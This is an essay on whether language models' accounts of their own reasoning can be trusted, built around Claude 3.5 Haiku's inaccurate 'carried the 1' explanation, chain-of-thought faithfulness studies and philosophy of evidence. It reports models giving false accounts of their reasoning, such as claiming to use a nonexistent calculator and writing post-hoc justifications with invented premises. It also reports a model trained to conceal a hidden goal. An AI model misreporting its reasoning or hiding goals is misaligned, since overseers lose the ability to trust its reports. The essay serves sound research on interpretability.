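# How much weight to give an AI system's reports about its own reasoning

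## What a model's report about its reasoning is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Companies train the best-known ones to hold conversations, and when asked how they reached an answer, these models readily give an explanation, usually a fluent and sensible one. Such an explanation is a self-report, meaning a statement that a system makes about its own states, reasoning or dispositions. People rely on self-reports when they debug a wrong answer or look for aims that a model might be hiding. AI researchers and philosophers disagree about how much weight these reports deserve. For a long time they had little evidence, because nobody could compare a model's account of a computation with the computation itself. Researchers can now make that comparison in a few cases.

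The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in October 2024.

The network works on the sum along two paths at once. In the approximate path, internal activity that stands for "something near 36 plus something near 60" sets off activity that stands for "the sum is near 92". The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9. The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, so it goes straight from that pair to "the sum ends in 5". A sum near 92 might be 91 or 94, and plenty of numbers end in 5, but only 95 fits both results.

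No step here carries a one. The schoolbook method needs a carry because it adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately. The rough path doesn't separate them, so its estimate already includes the ones digits.

Just after the model answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got there. Its explanation was that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to make 9. They also traced how the model computed 95 in this exchange, to check that the conversational wording had not changed the method, and found the same two paths.

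The account is partly right. "Added the ones" corresponds to the last-digit path, but the researchers found nothing that corresponds to the carry or the tens column. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes the case as one of omission, since the model left out its lookup tables, and calls accounts with this fault lossy rather than false. That seems too generous, because the account replaces the rough estimate with a carry instead of only leaving it out.

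The essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* reports that newer Claude models still describe carrying digits when asked how they added two numbers. Without tracing the computation behind those additions, though, we can't rule out that their accounts are true.

### How the researchers traced the sum

The work is in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's outputs by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce them. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each arithmetic feature. For a given prompt, they could draw an attribution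 graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

A graph of this kind describes the replacement model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by interfering with the original model. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit was wrong, as expected if separate paths supply the two digits. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which has no simple explanation. The 6-plus-9 feature was also unexpectedly active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, where the volume number was 36 and the journal's numbering started from 1959. Replacing it with the 9-plus-9 feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

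The tool holds fixed the pattern by which the network moves information between words, so it cannot show why the network used one word when processing another. The replacement model also reproduces the original imperfectly, and the graph shows the difference as unexplained error. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

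The interventions give good evidence that the two paths help to produce the 95. The claim that there is no carry anywhere is weaker, because the part the tool missed could contain one. The result also doesn't extend to language models in general. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate circuits for different digit positions in the models they studied, and concluded that some further mechanism probably handles the carries.

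### From text to activations and back

A model may add numbers one way and describe another partly because of how it runs. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a long list of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes this list as a shared memory that every layer of the network reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each later layer adds something, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens (called attention) and partly by processing what is already there. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one, adds it to the text,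 and runs the model again on the longer text.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues write this loop in *State over Tokens* (2025) as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>). The text at the next step is the current text plus one token, which the model M computes only from the current text. They compare this to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add only one word before each reset. The person has to write anything they want to keep on the board. Real systems also store earlier activations in a cache, but only to save time, since the model could recompute them all from the text.

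A model asked to explain its own sum can draw on more than the written "95" that anyone else can see. The text determines the activations, so the ones that produced 95 are still there, recomputed or cached, when the model writes its explanation, and attention lets later tokens draw on them. The essay on internal experience makes this point and rejects its author's earlier view that self-reports must be invented. The whiteboard analogy is misleading here because a person at a whiteboard has no such access to their last ten seconds of thought.

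A model that could in principle access its own internal activity may not do so, however, and it may be able to put only some of that activity into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of work by Gurnee and colleagues, describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report on and reason with. The set holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its internal activity, but the copied sentence contained no arithmetic. When they removed the reportable patterns, Claude's grammar remained fluent and it could still do simple recall. If the digit lookup in 36 + 59 is part of this automatic processing, it is less surprising that the model's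 account leaves it out.

Training explains the rest, and it happens in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge amount of mostly human text. That text includes many explanations of addition, which teach the reader to carry the one. It also includes people describing their thoughts and motives, which gives a model what *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, another Anthropic study, calls "a playbook for acting like introspective agents". Lindsey and colleagues explain the 36 + 59 mismatch along these lines. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations, but it learned to do sums because training favored whatever internal machinery got them right, and nothing in training required its explanations to match how it did the sums.

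Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a consistent manner of speaking, which changes what the model says about itself. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an invented name. Without the usual conversational format, the model completed the sentence with "pickleball". In its role as assistant, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. Post-training also changes some of the model's internal processing. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training on a message whose writer mentions, without apparent alarm, having taken a dangerous dose of medication. Internal patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the post-trained model while it was still reading the message, but in the pretrained model only once it began to write a reply.

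Post-training can also stop a model from reporting something about itself, so a model's denials need as much scrutiny as its claims. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The training penalized the model for mentioning the goal, so it kept the goal secret when asked. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

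### Three kinds of statement

People speak loosely of a model "explaining its reasoning", and the phrase covers statements that stand in quite different relations to the reasoning.

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. If asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write that it needs the third side, compute 25 + 144 = 169, take the square root to get 13, and add up the sides to get 30. The model can draw on those lines when it generates each later token, so the trace can affect the answer.

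An *after-the-fact explanation* is an account of how an answer was reached, given after the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sentence about carrying is an example. The model had already written 95, so the sentence cannot have helped produce it. A model could also write such a sentence from general knowledge of how people add, without consulting its own internal processes.

A *report of a present internal state* describes a condition that holds inside the model as it writes, such as which sport it has silently picked or whether it notices an unusual thought. Its truth depends on the model's current activations rather than on a series of past steps. A report can be accurate even if the model has not consulted those activations. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its training included the phrase. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* therefore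 also requires grounding, which means that the report depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would yield a different report. Researchers test for grounding by concept injection. They add the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model and check whether the model reports that concept.

A reasoning trace can also contain reports about the reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote partway through its trace that it was using a calculator. It had no calculator, and the attribution graph showed no sign of a calculation, only what looked like a guess. The number it wrote was part of the trace and could affect the final answer, but the statement about the calculator was a false report. Barez and colleagues blur the distinction between traces and reports by listing the model's account of adding 36 and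 59 among failures of chain of thought, although the model wrote it after the answer.

Because of this distinction, a bad result for one kind of report is limited evidence about the others. Haiku described its addition incorrectly afterwards, but this is no evidence that its traces have no effect on its answers, and only slight evidence about whether it could report a concept active at that moment.

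### Working and report

Traces are the most difficult case because the same words serve two purposes. A trace is *working* to the extent that the model uses it to reach the answer, and a *report* to the extent that it describes how the model gets there. A trace can help the model reach the answer while describing that process poorly.

There is good evidence that a model can use its trace to work out its answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped a model after each step of its trace and made it answer immediately. On one set of problems, it was right 2 percent of the time with no steps written, 27 percent after two steps, 77 percent after four, and 99 percent with the trace complete. If the model had settled on its answers before writing the trace, its accuracy would not have risen this way. But once a finished trace stated an answer outright, the model mostly copied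 that answer rather than going back over the steps.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters, at three successive stages of post-training. The finished model's written working raised accuracy even when Dalton fed it to the two earlier versions. Dalton then stopped the model from attending to chosen parts of its written working. Hiding only the line that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random line, apparently because the line before it still contained the carry. Hiding both lines changed the digit that depended on the carry significantly more often than hiding a random pair. It also changed other digits, so the lost carry may not be the whole cause. Still, writing "carry the 1" seems to have been part of how this model added, whereas the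 same words in Haiku's explanation came too late to affect the answer.

Levy and colleagues argue that a trace can contribute to a model's reasoning without describing it, and they give an example from arithmetic. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the products, so that 42 = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1. A program that writes each number down and reads the list back needs the 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42. Yet the list contains none of the multiplications, and a reader could not infer the rule from it with certainty. The program could even add 10 to each number when it writes and subtract 10 when it reads, so that the list ran 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them. Training that rewards only the final answer puts no pressure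 on a language model's trace to describe its reasoning, though the trace is more tempting to take at face value because it is in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), citing earlier work by Šekrst, similarly objects that readers treat text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, when the training gives them no grounds to.

Levy and colleagues go further and state flatly that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning matches what produced the answer. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that a trace can serve as working steps toward an answer without being faithful. Some traces are faithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues saw in the graph that it took the square root of 64, as its trace indicated. Barez and colleagues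 add that a faithful trace need not list every internal operation, as long as it correctly describes the causally important ones.

At the other extreme, a trace may neither help produce the answer nor accurately report how the model reached it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies cases in which the model's answer is fixed before the trace begins. When researchers pushed the activations toward a wrong answer, the model wrote reasoning to support that answer, sometimes inventing false premises and sometimes drawing a conclusion that did not follow from true ones. A reader with only the text cannot easily tell such a trace from one that helped produce the answer. Even so, when Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, it put 217 in the group whose central claims depend on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation.

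### Two questions about one sentence

"Carried the 1" raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how much the report should raise a reader's confidence that Haiku carried a one. That depends on whether Haiku would have written the same thing after adding some other way, and the graph indicates that it did add another way and still wrote this.

The second question is how a theory of the model should account for the report. Whether or not the report is true, the model produced it, so a theory that explained the answer 95 but not the report would leave out part of the model's behavior. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the report to imitation of human explanations, and its truth plays no part in their account. The disagreement is over whether a theorist may treat every self-report that way, or must sometimes accept what a report claims about the model unless they can give a good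 reason to reject it.

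## What it means for a theory to respect data

Philosophers who write about method use the word "data" for the things that a theorist must either fit into a theory or give good reason to leave out. People can dispute a datum in this sense, and it can even turn out to be false, but the theorist still can't ignore it.

### Accommodating, explaining and rejecting

Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, in *Is There A Sound Philosophical Method?*, summarize an account of data from their book *Philosophical Methodology* (2022). Data are the starting points of an inquiry, and they deserve every inquirer's attention, whatever theory that person favors. A claim counts as data if the inquirers, taken together, have good reason to believe it before they have a theory of the subject. Bengson, in *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, offers two candidates from thought experiments: that it is wrong to kill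 an innocent person for organs that would save five others, and that an alien could have a mental life without anything physically like a human brain. Bengson allows that perception, introspection and testimony can supply data too.

A theorist then has to both accommodate a datum, by offering a theory on which it is likely to be true, and explain why it is true. A theorist can do either without the other. For example, suppose someone tallied Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers and found that it nearly always describes the schoolbook method when asked how it added two numbers. The tally would make the next such description likely, but it wouldn't explain why the model gives it.

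A theorist may also reject a datum, or decline to explain it, but must then defend the decision. Bengson asks for strong reasons, to discourage people from discarding whatever doesn't suit them. The reasons needn't be conclusive or persuade an opponent, but making the theory simpler isn't reason enough. Bengson and his co-authors use simplicity only to break ties between theories that do about equally well at handling the data, supporting their own claims and fitting with the rest of what we know.

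Bengson's example concerns how people think. He asks where philosophers' verdicts about imaginary cases come from, and lists ten data that an answer should handle. One is that people reach these verdicts immediately, without consciously moving from other claims. Another is that people often can't name independent considerations strong enough to justify their confidence. Bengson argues that these data fit badly with inferentialism, the theory that people infer such verdicts from beliefs they already hold. He doesn't consider this decisive, since inferentialists could add to their theory or argue that some items on the list aren't really data.

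They may not need to do either for the datum about conscious steps, because it leaves room for inference outside awareness. If Bengson had written instead that people make no inference at all, inferentialists would have had to reject the datum outright. So a good deal depends on how much a theorist includes in the datum. The same is true of Haiku, where "Haiku wrote that it carried the 1" is a much more modest starting point than "Haiku carried the 1".

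Reviewers have complained that the account gives too little guidance. Landes, in a review of *Philosophical Methodology*, recommends the book but finds its practical advice often unclear because it is so abstract and has so few detailed cases. Stoljar (2025), also reviewing the book, suspects that its method just applies the general principles of rational belief to one particular goal. In the discussion under the authors' summary, the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen compares the method to a cake recipe whose instructions are to mix the ingredients well and not to burn the cake. Bengson replied that "explain the data" is a real instruction even if it doesn't come with directions for carrying it out.

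The complaint has some force for self-reports. On this account, what a report claims is a datum only if inquirers have good reason to believe it, and they disagree about whether a model's word gives them good reason. A theorist can use the account to work out what follows from calling something a datum, but not to decide whether "Haiku carried the 1" is one.

### Starting judgments that can give way

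An older method, reflective equilibrium, also begins with what people already believe. Nelson Goodman described the idea in the 1950s for rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice. The theorist starts from considered judgments, which are those people make in conditions favorable to judging well. Rawls set aside judgments people make when they are frightened, for example, or stand to gain from the answer.

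The theorist next looks for principles that would account for these judgments. Someone might hold that lying is always wrong, and also that it would be right to lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. The person would have to add an exception to the principle or give up the judgment about the murderer, and would keep adjusting principles and judgments until they were all consistent. Each starting judgment is therefore provisional.

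Bengson and colleagues object that beliefs can fit together well and still be inaccurate. For example, one person could trust every self-report from a language model and distrust every attribution graph, while another did the opposite. Both could have consistent beliefs, but at least one of them would be badly wrong. Lycan's *On Evidence in Philosophy* defends a wider version of the method, in which beliefs have to fit with science and common sense as well as with people's firmest intuitions. That version would rule out ignoring the graphs, but it doesn't settle whether a model's account of its own reasoning belongs among the starting judgments, or how readily we should give it up.

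### Records and the stable facts behind them

Philosophers of science often use "data" in a narrower sense, for the records that an experiment produces. In 1988 James Bogen and James Woodward argued that scientific theories mostly don't explain data in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates their point with the melting point of lead, which is about 327.5 °C. Repeated measurements give slightly different readings, because each reading also depends on the instrument and on small chance disturbances. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibers, the heavy footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside the laboratory were one such disturbance.

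Physicists use thermometer readings to infer a metal's melting point. They expect a theory of metals to explain the melting point, not to predict each reading, since no single theory could cover everything that influences the readings. Bogen and Woodward call stable, repeatable facts like the melting point *phenomena*.

Human observers also influence the data. Astronomers used to press a button when they saw a star cross a line in the telescope, and the times they recorded depended partly on how quickly they reacted, which no theory of the stars describes.

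Sometimes scientists do have to explain a single record. In April 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron with drops of oil, wrote "Publish" beside his data for one drop. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or his reason for leaving it out. The encyclopedia uses the case to argue that scientists need a better reason to exclude a record than that they didn't expect it. Bengson and colleagues hold philosophers who reject a datum to much the same standard.

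Haiku's sentence about carrying is a record in Bogen and Woodward's sense. The program that runs a language model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the model may word its explanation differently the next time. A theory of Haiku should account for any stable pattern in the explanations, but it needn't account for their exact wording.

But the same explanations might be evidence for two phenomena, how Haiku describes addition and how it adds. A large enough collection of explanations would establish how it describes addition. To learn how it adds, a researcher would also need some reason to think that the descriptions depend on how it adds, just as a thermometer is useful only because its reading depends on the temperature.

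### The retreat to "it seems to me"

The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that a certain kind of caution does harm in philosophy. It is similar to replacing "Haiku carried the 1" with "Haiku wrote that it carried the 1", which looks harmless. He first made the case in a 2004 article and then in *Evidence in Philosophy* (2007), a chapter of his book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*.

His argument concerns verdicts about cases like this one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) recounts from a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and by coincidence he also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but it doesn't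 seem to be knowledge. If it isn't, knowledge must be more than justified true belief.

Suppose a critic disputes the verdict. We may want to fall back on a claim the critic will grant, that it *seems* to us that Smith doesn't know. Williamson traces this temptation to an assumption he calls Evidence Neutrality, which says that inquirers can always, in principle, agree on whether something counts as evidence. He thinks philosophers lose a lot by retreating in this way, because they replace evidence about knowledge, which bore directly on theories of knowledge, with evidence about their own psychology. They then need a further argument to reach any conclusion about knowledge, and skeptics can ask why anyone should trust the verdicts at all.

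Williamson rejects the assumption instead. Weatherson (2009) quotes him in *Evidence Neutrality* as saying that some skeptics challenge so much that too little shared evidence remains to judge their claims. Williamson concludes that our evidence in philosophy consists of facts to which we have appropriate access, and that most of these facts aren't about psychology. A fact doesn't stop being evidence just because a critic disputes it.

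Weatherson's reply is the strongest, and it matters most here because it uses testimony. If a trusted friend tells you that the football club Celtic won today, and you already know that a win would make them champions, you conclude that they are champions. Your evidence could be that Celtic won or that your friend said so. Weatherson finds the second much more plausible. Replacing "Celtic won" with "my friend said that Celtic won" doesn't make your inference any worse, because the new premise is more secure, which makes up for its weaker logical support for the conclusion.

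Replacing a premise with the claim that it is intuitive doesn't always work. One argument for vegetarianism uses the premise that people can have a healthy diet without meat. Saying that this is *intuitively* true would impress nobody, because the evidence for it comes from nutrition science. Weatherson concludes that we should ask how much support the psychological evidence, that the premise seems true to people, would give by itself. In some cases it may give a great deal, and then the replacement weakens the argument only slightly.

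People who read a model's self-report are in the same position as the friend's listener. They have read that Haiku carried the 1, but they haven't judged it for themselves. Unless the report gives them knowledge of the carry, they give up no better evidence by treating it only as something the model wrote. On Williamson's own view that evidence consists of facts, "Haiku carried the 1" couldn't be evidence for anything, because the attribution graph indicates that Haiku didn't carry it. But his argument does imply that if models' reports turned out to be a good source of knowledge about their reasoning, a critic couldn't cancel their value just by refusing to accept them.

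In his later work, Williamson worries more about theorists who trust their data too much. In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) argues that many verdicts on imaginary cases come from mental rules of thumb, which are reliable enough to be useful but sometimes produce errors. Philosophers who insist that every theory must fit these verdicts will sometimes reject a true theory, or they will overfit. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he explains that scientists who complicate a model until it matches every data point tend to match the errors too, so the model predicts new data poorly. They do better with a simpler model that fits the existing data less closely.

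This conflicts with Bengson and colleagues' view that simplicity only breaks ties. It is also hard to reconcile with Williamson's earlier position. In a discussion on Leiter's blog (2025), one commenter objects that the later work's "data", which can be false, bring back the psychological evidence that Williamson had told philosophers to avoid.

The warning about overfitting applies to the sum 36 + 59. A theorist determined to defend Haiku's explanation could add a hidden carry to the two paths that the researchers found, and the tracing doesn't rule one out. But a theorist who adds it only because the model mentioned a carry is complicating the theory to fit what may well be an error.

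### Three demands in one phrase

Someone who says that a theory of Haiku must respect Haiku's report might want the theory to explain why the model wrote it. They might want the theorist to treat the report's claim as having some evidence in its favor, or they might want a theory on which the claim is true. People who argue about whether reports are hypotheses or data often don't make clear which of these they mean.

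Even a theorist who thinks that self-reports reveal nothing about how a model works has to explain a model's report about its own reasoning, at least as part of a pattern, because the report is part of the model's behavior. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they suggested that Haiku had learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's heterophenomenology, a method for studying what people say about their own minds, likewise treats those statements as data and leaves open whether they are true.

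Hardly anyone argues that a theory must count a report as true, whether the report comes from a model or a person. Bengson and colleagues let theorists reject data, and reflective equilibrium lets them give up considered judgments. The closest exception is an old view of scientific observation that the philosopher Carl Hempel called the phenomenalist account. Its supporters held that observers can be certain only of how things appear to them, so the best observation reports describe only that. Even they would not have extended this certainty to "I carried the one", which describes a step in a calculation and which a person could say sincerely after recalling the answer from memory.

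The real dispute is about evidence. A report can need explaining and still be almost useless as evidence, as shown by an episode from the history of physics that is also told in the encyclopedia's entry on observation. Two laboratories, one run by Ernest Rutherford and the other by a physicist named Pettersson, were bombarding elements to see whether they gave off particles. Observers watched a screen for the faint flashes that particles make when they hit it. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon, and Rutherford's didn't. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, switched between the normal setup and one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way.

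Chadwick had in effect measured a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a report is if what it describes is true than if a specific alternative is true. The ratio for the reports of flashes was close to 1, so they gave almost no reason to believe in the particles. The same calculation applies to Haiku. With invented numbers, Haiku might report carrying a one in 90 percent of the cases where it did, and in 30 percent of the cases where it added some other way. The ratio would then be 3, and a reader who had thought the two methods equally likely should be 75 percent confident that Haiku carried. If Haiku would report carrying 90 percent of the time in both cases, the reader should stay at 50 percent.

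People can disagree about such numbers without knowing them exactly. Some people think a self-report deserves some trust from the start, as a friend's word does, while others think it deserves none until someone has run a test like Chadwick's.

A report may deserve some weight without making its content a datum. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who had given the carry a 1 percent chance should raise it only to about 3 percent. The report is then some evidence for the carry, but it doesn't give the reader good reason to believe in it, which Bengson and colleagues require of a datum.

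Choosing between "hypothesis" and "datum" is complicated because the words can apply to different things. The fact that Haiku wrote "carried the 1" is a datum for everybody, but the claim that it actually carried a one is a hypothesis, which the report may support strongly, weakly or not at all. A hypothesis can become a datum once people have good enough reason to believe it. For example, doctors treat a patient's temperature as a datum, not just the thermometer's reading, because they already know that thermometers respond to temperature.

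## The case for treating reports as data a theory must respect

If a friend says she thinks it will rain, you may doubt that it will, but you would hardly doubt that she thinks so or ask for her evidence that she does. The philosopher Davidson (2001) calls this first-person authority in his essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. When people sincerely state their present beliefs, wants or intentions, we presume that they are right, which we don't do when someone else makes the same claim about them. The strongest case for treating self-reports as data starts with this practice and the question of whether it could extend to machines.

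Davidson allows that the presumption can fail, because people are sometimes wrong about their own beliefs and other people's evidence can show it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer compared speakers to eyewitnesses, but Davidson objects that we stop listening to an eyewitness who has proved unreliable, while people keep a special claim to be right about their own attitudes even after someone has shown one of their statements to be wrong. People also usually say what they believe without consulting any evidence, so their authority can't come from having better evidence.

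This authority is limited. Suppose someone says she noticed that the house was on fire. On Davidson's account, she has special authority about whether she believes there is a fire, but not about whether there is one. Her word carries less weight on how the fire caused her belief, which is a more complicated matter. "I carried the 1" is also a claim about how one thing led to another, so even a person has only weak authority about it.

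### Three explanations of a speaker's authority

Davidson argues that we couldn't understand anyone without presuming that they know their own minds. Suppose Davidson says "Wagner died happy", and both he and a listener know he holds the sentence true. If he also knows what he means by it, he knows what he believes. The listener may not know what he believes, because she has to work out his meaning from clues such as his actions and his education.

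Davidson uses a thought experiment to explain why we should presume that speakers know what they mean. Two people with no common language are left alone to learn to communicate. The listener has only the speaker's sounds and the events around them to go on, so she can interpret the sounds only if he uses them fairly consistently. If he does, they generally mean what he intends them to mean. She could therefore never discover a speaker who was understandable but usually wrong about his own meaning.

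Some commentators instead find the argument in Davidson's remark that speakers can do no better, in saying what their own sentence means, than to reuse its words. Davidson could say, for example, that his sentence "Wagner died happy" is true just when Wagner died happy. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* objects that anyone can produce a true sentence of this form, even about Spanish words they don't understand. The objection matters for language models because they could produce such sentences endlessly.

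Davidson's explanation extends to a model only if we can interpret its words, which users do every day, and if those words have the right history. Davidson imagines lightning turning a dead tree into his exact physical double, which then talks just as he would. He denies that the double means anything by its words, because it never learned them in contact with the things they stand for. He adds in a note that an artificial object could think if it had time to acquire such a history.

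Philosophers dispute whether training on human text is enough. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say the text arguably gives a model an indirect causal link to the world. They also discuss a proposal that post-training supplies what is still missing by favoring internal states that help the model get facts right. If so, we could presume that Haiku knows it believes the sum is 95, but we would have learned nothing about whether it knows how it reached that answer.

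The philosopher Richard Moran offers a different explanation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2012). He rejects the idea that people know their minds by a privileged kind of inner observation. His view builds on an example from Gareth Evans, which Golob quotes. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the world, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be a war, rather than examining your mind. Moran thinks this works because what you believe is up to you, and in concluding that there won't be a war, you come to believe it.

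McGeer, who defends a similar view, concludes that people's authority comes from their capacity to shape their own states, not from their accuracy in describing them. We owe people deference because we treat them as rational and responsible. Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, objects that Moran's account risks circularity or regress, and that it has trouble with beliefs people didn't form by deliberating.

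Moran's explanation applies to a model only if the model can make up its mind and then stand by the result, and the evidence that models do this is weak. Millière and Buckner note that models' answers vary with the wording of the prompt, which makes it doubtful that they have stable beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that the confidence models report in claims breaks basic rules of probability, as being 70 percent sure of a claim and 50 percent sure of its opposite would. Even a model with settled beliefs would gain no authority about its past calculations, because thinking about 36 + 59 now can settle what the sum is but not how the model worked it out a minute ago.

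Dorit Bar-On's *Speaking My Mind* (2004) explains the authority people have about their own minds by what they do when they speak about them. "I hope it stops raining" can express a hope much as a groan expresses pain, although only the sentence can be true or false. We don't ask the speaker how she found out about her hope, because the hope itself led her to speak, without her having to find out about it first.

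A model would therefore need to have the state, and the state would have to prompt the words. A model might write "I'm not sure" because it is in some state of uncertainty, or only because people often write this in similar places. Bar-On's explanation would cover only the first case, so whether it applies to models depends partly on whether their reports are grounded. It wouldn't apply to Haiku's sentence about carrying, which recounts a past event and doesn't express a present state.

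### Experiences as data

Another argument is that a science of the mind has to explain experiences as well as behavior. *Turning hard problems on their heads* (Hutto, 2005) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that a science of consciousness should "connect first-person data to third-person data". Third-person data are things anyone can observe, such as behavior and brain activity. First-person data are the experiences themselves, such as how a pain feels. On this view, a theory that explained everything people say and do about pain, but not how pain feels, would be incomplete. Dennett replies that the data are only what people say and believe about their experiences.

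Chalmers accepts that a narrow class of beliefs, which people form by attending directly to an experience, cannot be false. Hutto thinks even this limited claim has a serious drawback, because nobody could have an independent standard for checking such beliefs.

The psychologist Max Velmans wants to keep experiences as data. His *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* proposes that researchers assume by default that people have the experiences they report, while treating no report as complete or beyond correction. He points to medicine, where one database listed more than 148,000 publications on pain between 1966 and 1998. These researchers measured pain mainly by asking people about it, and in 2005 there was still no valid physiological measure of how pain feels. Velmans also asks how aspirin could remove pain if pain were only a false belief.

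His caution has a historical basis. In the early twentieth century, psychologists trained observers to break their experience down into its simplest sensations. Oswald Külpe's laboratory found fewer than 12,000, while Edward Titchener's found more than 44,435. Velmans attributes the difference largely to how each laboratory had trained its observers. Post-training raises the same worry about language models, since it also shapes how they describe themselves.

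Velmans also describes a report that helped overturn a theory about the mechanism of thought. The behaviorist John Watson held that thinking consists of tiny movements of the speech muscles. In 1947 a researcher named Smith tested this by having all his muscles temporarily paralyzed with the drug curare. He said afterwards he had been able to think and remember as well as ever. If Watson had been right, Smith would have had no thoughts to remember, so his report was strong evidence against the theory.

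Velmans is writing about people, and part of his case doesn't apply to machines. He points out that experimenters have experiences too and usually try a procedure on themselves before trying it on anyone else, but no researcher can try being a language model. Smith's report is the better precedent because it concerned thinking and not only feeling. But it counted against Watson because Smith was unlikely to give it if he hadn't been thinking, whereas a model that has learned from human writing might describe thoughts whether or not it had any.

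### Reasons and mechanisms

Someone might defend Haiku's report by saying that critics expect the wrong thing from it. People who explain a conclusion usually give their reasons rather than describe what happened in their brains. If a man says he thinks his neighbor is home because her light is on, he isn't describing his neurons, so a brain scan alone would hardly prove him wrong.

Millière and Buckner describe philosophical accounts that place reasoning at this level. According to Paul Boghossian, for example, people make an inference only if they take their premises to justify their conclusion. Other, less demanding accounts count certain computations as reasoning whether or not the system takes its premises to justify its conclusion.

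Haiku's account of 36 + 59 is a good justification because it shows that the answer is 95, and a diagram of the model's circuits could not refute it. A teacher who knew the answer by heart might justify it to a pupil in the same way.

But Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, and it replied that it had carried the 1. To defend that reply as a justification, we have to treat it as answering a different question, why the sum is 95.

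Another defense is that Haiku was describing what it did, but was describing the algorithm rather than the mechanism that carried it out. Millière and Buckner explain that different mechanisms can carry out the same algorithm, as a computer chip and a person with a pencil might both do long division. Haiku's two paths may therefore be an unfamiliar way of carrying out the schoolbook method.

They also describe how to test such a claim. Researchers try to match the circuit's internal states to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The schoolbook method has a variable for the carry, and changing it from 1 to 0 in 36 + 59 would give 85 instead of 95. If Haiku uses this method, it should have an internal state that acts the same way, but Lindsey and colleagues found none. Their tool could have missed one, but without evidence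 that such a state exists, the defense is unsupported.

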